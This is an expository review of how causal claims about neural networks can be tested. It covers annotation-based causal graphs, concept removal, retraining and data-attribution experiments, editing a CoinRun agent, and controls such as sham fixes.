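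The template fixes in advance which variables can cause which. The thesis describes this as a way for users to build in their own hypothesis about the model. The regression then estimates the strength of each arrow, but it can't show that an arrow is missing or points the wrong way. The researchers also tried an algorithm that infers the direction of each arrow from the annotations. The two versions often ranked the features differently. For Inception V3 and the colour-biased cutlery, both versions found similar features but ranked them in nearly the opposite order. The results therefore depend on which version is used, and the data do not settle which one to choose.

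A toy example in the thesis shows that annotations may reveal little about why a model gives an answer. The model answers "bedroom" for a photograph containing a blue bed and "not bedroom" for one containing a red table. The cause might be the bed, the colour blue, or both, and more photographs would not help if all the beds were blue and all the tables red.

Anything that workers don't mention can also be a confounder. They recorded objects, colours and shapes, but not the lighting, the camera angle or the distance. In the stop-sign example, they might have written down "snow" and "white" but not "dim", which would have made snow appear to be a cause. Because only one worker labelled each image, an idiosyncratic label can also become a feature, which may be how "guitar keychain" got into the results.

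Using saliency maps to collect the data creates a less obvious problem. Workers name what the map highlights, and the map depends on the network, so a yellow background that is present but not highlighted may count as absent. The annotations then describe partly the photograph and partly how the network and the saliency method responded to it, which makes them a poor basis for estimating what would happen if the background changed.

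Biswas and colleagues made their "interventions" in this analysis by removing arrows from the graph and calculating what should follow. They did not change any photographs. Whether the calculation predicts the effect of a real change depends on the assumptions above.

The researchers did include a check, which they call causality verification. They compared photographs containing the five features with the largest estimated effects with photographs containing the five with the smallest, and asked whether the network answered correctly more often on the former:

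$$P(\text{effect} \mid \text{cause}) > P(\text{effect} \mid \neg\text{cause})$$

This test compares how often the model gives a particular output for photographs that happen to contain different features. A feature can therefore pass the test just because it tends to appear alongside the real cause. Water would pass for the invented classifier, even though that classifier ignores it.

Even this lenient check often failed. With the template, the inequality held in an average of 43% of cases for Inception V3 and 57% for SqueezeNet. With the other way of drawing the graph, the averages were 37.5% and 49.8%. One would expect the inequality to hold about half the time if the strongest and weakest features were interchangeable. The researchers suggest that the networks may have used features that nobody annotated and that the choice of images may have affected the results.

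A test on new photographs was not much more encouraging. For each class, the researchers searched the web for ten photographs showing each of its five strongest features. The expected class was the network's first choice for 34% to 41% of the photographs, depending on the version of the method, and one of its first two choices for 68% to 74%. If the network was choosing between only three classes, random guessing would achieve 33% and 67%. Using new data could have made this a good test, but the results give little reason to trust the estimates.

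### Removing a concept inside the network

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, also look for causes that people can put into words, but they test them by intervening in the network's computation. They remove a concept such as "harbour" from the list of numbers that represents a photograph inside the network, then run the rest of the computation. If the answer changes, the concept mattered for that photograph.

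To find out which part of the representation stands for "harbour", they translate it into CLIP's representation, where they can get a direction for any word from captions that contain it. If the directions for different concepts are at right angles, removing a concept is simple:

$$r = z - (c \cdot z)\,c$$

Here $z$ is the original representation, $c$ is the concept's unit-length direction, and $r$ is what remains. If the directions overlap, the researchers use a more general formula that removes one concept without changing the others' scores. They then translate the result back.

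This produces two kinds of explanation. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose removal changes the answer, so removing only some of them would not change it. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that, if kept, preserves the answer whatever happens to the others. For some correctly classified photographs of ships, keeping "harbour" alone was enough for the network to answer "ship".

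This method improves on the annotation method by comparing a photograph with an altered version of itself, so the lighting and camera angle can't differ between the two unless the removal changes them. It can also find combinations of concepts, which a regression on separate features would miss. The researchers didn't need any workers, because the concepts came from a list of 150 to 300 words.

But captions with the word "harbour" are probably also associated with water, cranes and ships, so removing that direction could remove part of the ship. The operation would then be fat-handed, like an edit that changes the boat together with the water. Translating between the two representations also loses information. In a test with one network, VGG19, translating to CLIP and back without removing anything reduced the measured strength of "horns" from 0.99 to 0.44.

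The abductive explanations also assume that if "harbour" is enough when all the other concepts are removed, it is still enough when some are put back. Canizales and colleagues rely on this assumption because proving it would mean testing every combination of the other concepts, which is impossible with hundreds of them. When they put back up to ten random concepts, the assumption held in 53% to 99% of checks, depending on the network and the class. They proved that the contrastive explanations do not need this assumption, which makes those explanations safer.

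Some of the results are hard to believe. One of the most widely applicable explanations for "ship" consisted of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea", and the explanations for photographs of farmland included "fairy" and "coal". The network may respond to a visual pattern that CLIP loosely associates with these words, or the translation may be wrong. Someone who read "coal" as a claim about the photographs would need to test it on pictures of farmland, for instance by comparing fields with dark and light soil or by recolouring the soil in the same photograph.

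## Testing beliefs about training by retraining or editing the model

A company whose network misses stop signs in snow may conclude that its training data contained too few snowy photographs. It can test this only by changing the data and retraining the network. Testing a belief about the network's insides, such as "this unit makes the agent avoid obstacles", calls for editing the network itself.

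### A fair retraining experiment

The obvious test is to add 1,000 photographs of stop signs in snow, retrain the network and check whether it finds more signs in new snowy photographs. An improvement could come from the snow, but it could also come from training on 1,000 more stop signs, from the dim light in many of the added photographs, or from different random starting weights.

To separate these explanations, an experimenter can prepare several versions of the training data and train a number of networks on each, using different random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the photographs). Suppose, as in the earlier example, that dim light is the real problem and snow makes no difference. The invented results might look like this:

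| Added to the training data | Average accuracy on new snowy photographs, ten networks each |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| 1,000 stop signs in bright, clear weather | 45% |
| 1,000 stop signs in dim light without snow | 60% |
| 1,000 stop signs in snow, mostly in dim light | 61% |

Adding snowy photographs raises accuracy by 21 points. Adding the same number of dim photographs without snow raises it by 20 points, and adding the same number of bright photographs raises it by 5. The original data therefore lacked dim photographs rather than snowy ones, although the 21-point gain alone would seem to confirm a lack of snowy ones.

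Averages matter because networks trained on the same data differ. If their accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two averages of $k$ networks each has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

With $\sigma$ = 3 points, this is 1.3 points for ten networks per version and 4.2 points for one. A company that trained a single network on each version would see snow exceed dim light by five points or more about one time in six.

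If nobody can find more snowy photographs, the experimenter can retrain the network after removing half of those in the training data, and compare the result with removing the same number of other photographs. A larger drop in accuracy from removing the snowy photographs would show that the network benefits from them, but not that adding more would help. Published evidence is seldom this good, and most of the visual analytics papers that Subramonyam and Hullman examined did not measure the effect of acting on an insight.

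### Tennis rackets and the people holding them

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, changed training photographs to stop a network from relying on the wrong objects. The network, trained on COCO, detected 86.6% of tennis rackets when a person was in the photograph but only 41.2% when nobody was. In photographs containing both, covering the person changed the network's prediction about the racket 63% of the time. A saliency map could have hidden this reliance on people, since in one example the person looked unimportant in the map, but the network missed the racket once the person was gone.

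The training data may explain this, since 99% of the photographs with rackets also contain a person, compared with 54% of all photographs. To weaken this link, the researchers took photographs with both and made copies with a grey box over either the person or the racket, in equal numbers. The equal numbers matter because if the researchers had covered only people, every grey box would have come with a racket, and the network could have learned to look for grey boxes.

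Plumb and colleagues checked about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which covering the second object changed the network's answer about the first at least 40% of the time. They then retrained the relevant part of the network's last layer. Over eight trials, average precision rose from 46.2% to 47.3% when the second object's presence did not predict the first's. The difference in detection rate between photographs with and without the second object shrank by 14.2%, and the difference in false alarm rate by 28.1%. Most of the dependence therefore remained, perhaps because earlier layers, which they had not retrained, already mixed information about the two objects.

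A more controlled experiment in the same paper gives better evidence about causes. For each of 13 pairs of objects, the researchers built training sets of 2,000 photographs. Each object appeared in half the photographs in every set, and the researchers varied only how often the two appeared together. For eight pairs, the networks relied more on the second object as the correlation grew stronger. For the other five, they seemed to rely on it little or not at all, even when the two objects nearly always appeared together.

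Conversely, in the full dataset, covering people often changed the network's answer about toothbrushes, although people are no more common in photographs with toothbrushes than in others. (Covering a person may also hide a hand or mouth that helps identify the toothbrush.) Counting which objects appear together is therefore a poor way to find out what a network has learned.

The paper also shows why a single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence. A network that told runways from streets relied on aeroplanes, and retraining raised its balanced precision from 48.9% to 83.2% on average over sixteen trials. The improvement had a standard deviation of 7.3 points, so almost any single trial would have shown it. A rival method lowered balanced precision by 1.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8.6. If its results follow a bell curve, a single trial would have shown an improvement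 about 45% of the time.

### Estimating the effect of every training photograph

Retraining experiments require a suspect. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, instead estimated how each training photograph affects a given prediction. They trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. For each test photograph, they recorded every network's margin, which is its score for the right label minus its highest score for a wrong one. They then fitted a simple formula:

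$$\text{margin} \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{j \in S'} \theta_j$$

Here $S'$ is the set of photographs in a network's training data, $\theta_j$ is the estimated effect of including photograph $j$, and $\theta_0$ is a constant. Each network took 17 seconds to train, so a machine with eight graphics processors could train about 40,000 a day. Across all subset sizes and both datasets, the researchers trained about four million networks.

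Estimates from random halves might not predict the effect of removing a chosen group, so the researchers removed groups of 10 to 1,280 photographs, retrained, and compared the real effects with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for the second dataset. Many predictions also depended on surprisingly few photographs. For about half of the test photographs examined, removing about 250 particular training photographs, or 0.5% of the total, was enough to make networks misclassify the test photograph on average.

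The formula could identify the training photographs that push a network towards calling a boat on land an aeroplane. Someone looking at them might conclude that white, pointed shapes cause the error. But this belief also comes from looking at pictures and needs testing, because the formula estimates which photographs matter, not which of their properties do. One test would be to remove other photographs with white, pointed shapes and retrain. The formula also can't predict the effect of photographs that nobody has collected, so it can't directly test a belief that the training set had too few of some kind. Ilyas and colleagues stress that it describes networks trained in a certain way, not one specific network.

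### Cheaper estimates, checked against retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid training thousands of networks. They give each training example a weight $w_i$, normally 1, and work backwards through every step of one training run to calculate how a tiny change in each weight would affect the output $f$. Removing a group $S$ should then change the output by roughly

$$-\sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

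They also fix the starting weights and the order of the data, so that retraining on the same examples gives the same network. They therefore estimate how one particular network would have turned out with different data.

Removing a random 1% of CIFAR-10 and retraining gave a rank correlation of 0.96 between predicted and real outcomes, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The estimates get worse as more data is removed, because the calculation assumes small changes. Each test example also takes three to five times as much computation as training the network once.

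Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the cost when someone wants to study many predictions. One backward calculation can cover a weighted mixture of predictions, and their method, SPELL, estimates the separate effects from a limited number of mixtures. They compared its estimates for 500 predictions with the results of retraining 300 models:

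| Method | Backward calculations | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | Short stories, 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Using a fifth of the backward calculations roughly halves the agreement with real retraining. A correlation of 0.45 may be high enough to help someone choose which photographs to remove in an experiment, but it is too low for the predictions to replace the experiment. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) offers a different approach and proves that its prediction error can be made as small as desired if training is stable in a certain sense. So far, the evidence that real training meets this condition comes from minimal experiments with a program called microgpt.

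For agents that learn by acting, the effect of a single training example is hard to measure. *RL-IF* (2026) notes that removing one record of an agent's experience often hardly changes its final behaviour, while repeated training runs differ substantially from each other. Its tests therefore remove 4,096 records at a time.

Most of these methods predict the effect of a group of examples by adding up their individual effects. *Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for such estimates, explicitly states the assumption that effects add up. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that this ignores interactions between examples. If the training data contains two nearly identical photographs of a boat on a trailer, removing only one may change nothing, while removing both makes the network miss such boats.

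People also have to specify which change to the training they mean. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared removing a training example with giving it more weight, using a model simple enough that they could compute the effects accurately. Ranking the examples by the effect of each change gave different orders. So "This photograph caused the mistake" may be true if it means that removing the photograph would prevent the mistake, but false if it means that adding a second copy would make the mistake worse.

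### Blinding a game-playing agent

Researchers can test beliefs about a network's parts by editing the network, without retraining it. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin while dodging buzzsaws and moving enemies. The agent's network takes in each frame and outputs a move and an estimate of the agent's chance of finishing the level.

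The researchers used Integrated Gradients to score how signals in a middle layer raised or lowered this estimate. A program then grouped the scores into a few directions, each a combination of the layer's units. They looked at the parts of frames that activated each direction most and concluded that one direction detected buzzsaws and another detected enemies moving left.

If that is right, removing the buzzsaw direction should make the agent run into buzzsaws. The researchers removed each direction by the same kind of subtraction that Canizales and colleagues used for concepts, but they built it into the next layer's weights, so that this layer never received the signal in any frame. Each version of the agent then played 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels it failed, by what it hit:

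| Agent and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

This is much better evidence than a saliency map, because the researchers predicted a change in behaviour and then measured it. The two edits are also controls for each other. If removing any direction from this layer damaged the agent generally, both edits would have increased all kinds of failure, but each mainly increased the predicted kind.

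The buzzsaw edit caused only about 39% as many extra buzzsaw failures as making the buzzsaws invisible did. Further edits reached about 50% before they began to harm the agent's other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The edits are good evidence that the agent uses this direction to avoid buzzsaws, but not that it relies on this direction alone. Lee and colleagues describe a related problem in which several different features can each appear to control the same behaviour.

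Removing the direction for left-moving enemies also made the agent hit more right-moving ones, in 97 levels instead of 12. The researchers report no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, but this increase is too large to be chance. They note that enemies can turn around, so some of them may have been moving left when the agent should have reacted. The removed direction may also respond to some right-moving enemies. Recording which way each enemy was moving shortly before the collision would help to distinguish these explanations.

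Hilton and colleagues also used retraining to examine their suspicion that networks develop understandable features only if their training is varied enough. They trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged what percentage of each agent's features made sense. The average rose from 20% with 100 levels to 84% with 100,000, although it dipped in between. The ratings were very subjective, and for one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher said 52.5% of the features made sense and the other said 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis "highly unproven".

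### When a fix works for another reason

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, give an example of an improvement that did not confirm the diagnosis behind it. They studied programs that answer questions about photographs. These programs often ignore the photograph and favour common answers, so they do badly on a test in which different answers are common.

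Other researchers had trained these programs to pay attention to the regions that people considered relevant, and accuracy on this test had improved. The natural explanation was that the programs now looked in the right places. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the wrong places. The table shows average accuracy over five runs for two such methods, HINT and SCR:

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
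|---|---|---|
| None (original program) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant, based on human judgements | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |

Using the right regions made no difference. Both methods lowered accuracy on the training questions, which the researchers think made the programs rely less on common answers. They reached 48.9% accuracy with a simple penalty that did not use regions.

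A control called a sham fix answers this objection. It repeats the whole procedure but replaces the supposedly important ingredient with an irrelevant one. In the stop-sign experiment, the sham fix uses bright photographs without snow. For the tennis rackets, it would cover equally large objects that have nothing to do with rackets. Plumb and colleagues compared their method with one that removes the person or the racket at random. Random removal also narrowed the gaps in accuracy, but it isn't a true sham because it made the data more balanced.

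It also helps to predict where a fix should not help. If a network stops using a clue that is usually right, it should do slightly worse on ordinary photographs. The repaired COCO network's mean average precision did fall, from 64.1% to 63.7%. An improvement on every kind of photograph would have suggested that the extra training had helped more generally.

### When an edited network behaves unlike the original

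A different problem with editing is that it can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose two units' activations always lie within a circle of radius $r$ around zero, and one input gives $(r, 0)$ while another gives $(0, r)$. An experimenter who copies the second unit's activation from the second input into the first gets $(r, r)$. Each value is normal on its own, but the point is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the circle.

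Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention shifted a model's internal states away from those it normally produces. The shifts are harmless if they don't affect later layers. But an unusual state can activate a pathway that normally does nothing, and the resulting behaviour may appear to confirm the experimenter's belief.

This could affect the CoinRun edits. When a buzzsaw is on the screen, the edited network receives nothing from the buzzsaw direction while other signals still indicate a buzzsaw, a combination that may never have occurred in training. The game with invisible buzzsaws provides a check because it removes the buzzsaw from the picture without editing the network. Both changes mainly increased collisions with buzzsaws, so it is less likely that the edit merely disrupted the agent's play in general.

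Experimenters can also replace a signal with one that occurs naturally instead of setting it to zero. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, calls this probably the most principled option. But as the circle example shows, mixing natural signals from different inputs can still produce an unnatural state, so the inputs should be as similar as possible. In CoinRun, an experimenter could draw the same frame without the buzzsaw and copy only the value along the buzzsaw direction from that frame.

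Another control is to measure how unusual the edited state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, flags edited activations whose distance from the normal average, scaled by the usual spread, exceeds 2. This threshold seems too strict for large components. In a component with 100 units, ordinary activations would typically be about 10 away from the average, so the library would flag nearly everything. Comparing the distances of edited activations with those of unedited ones would avoid this.

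An unusual state is not always misleading, so such warnings also need testing. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests them on cases where the researchers know which edits mislead, and scores detectors by whether they pick out those edits.
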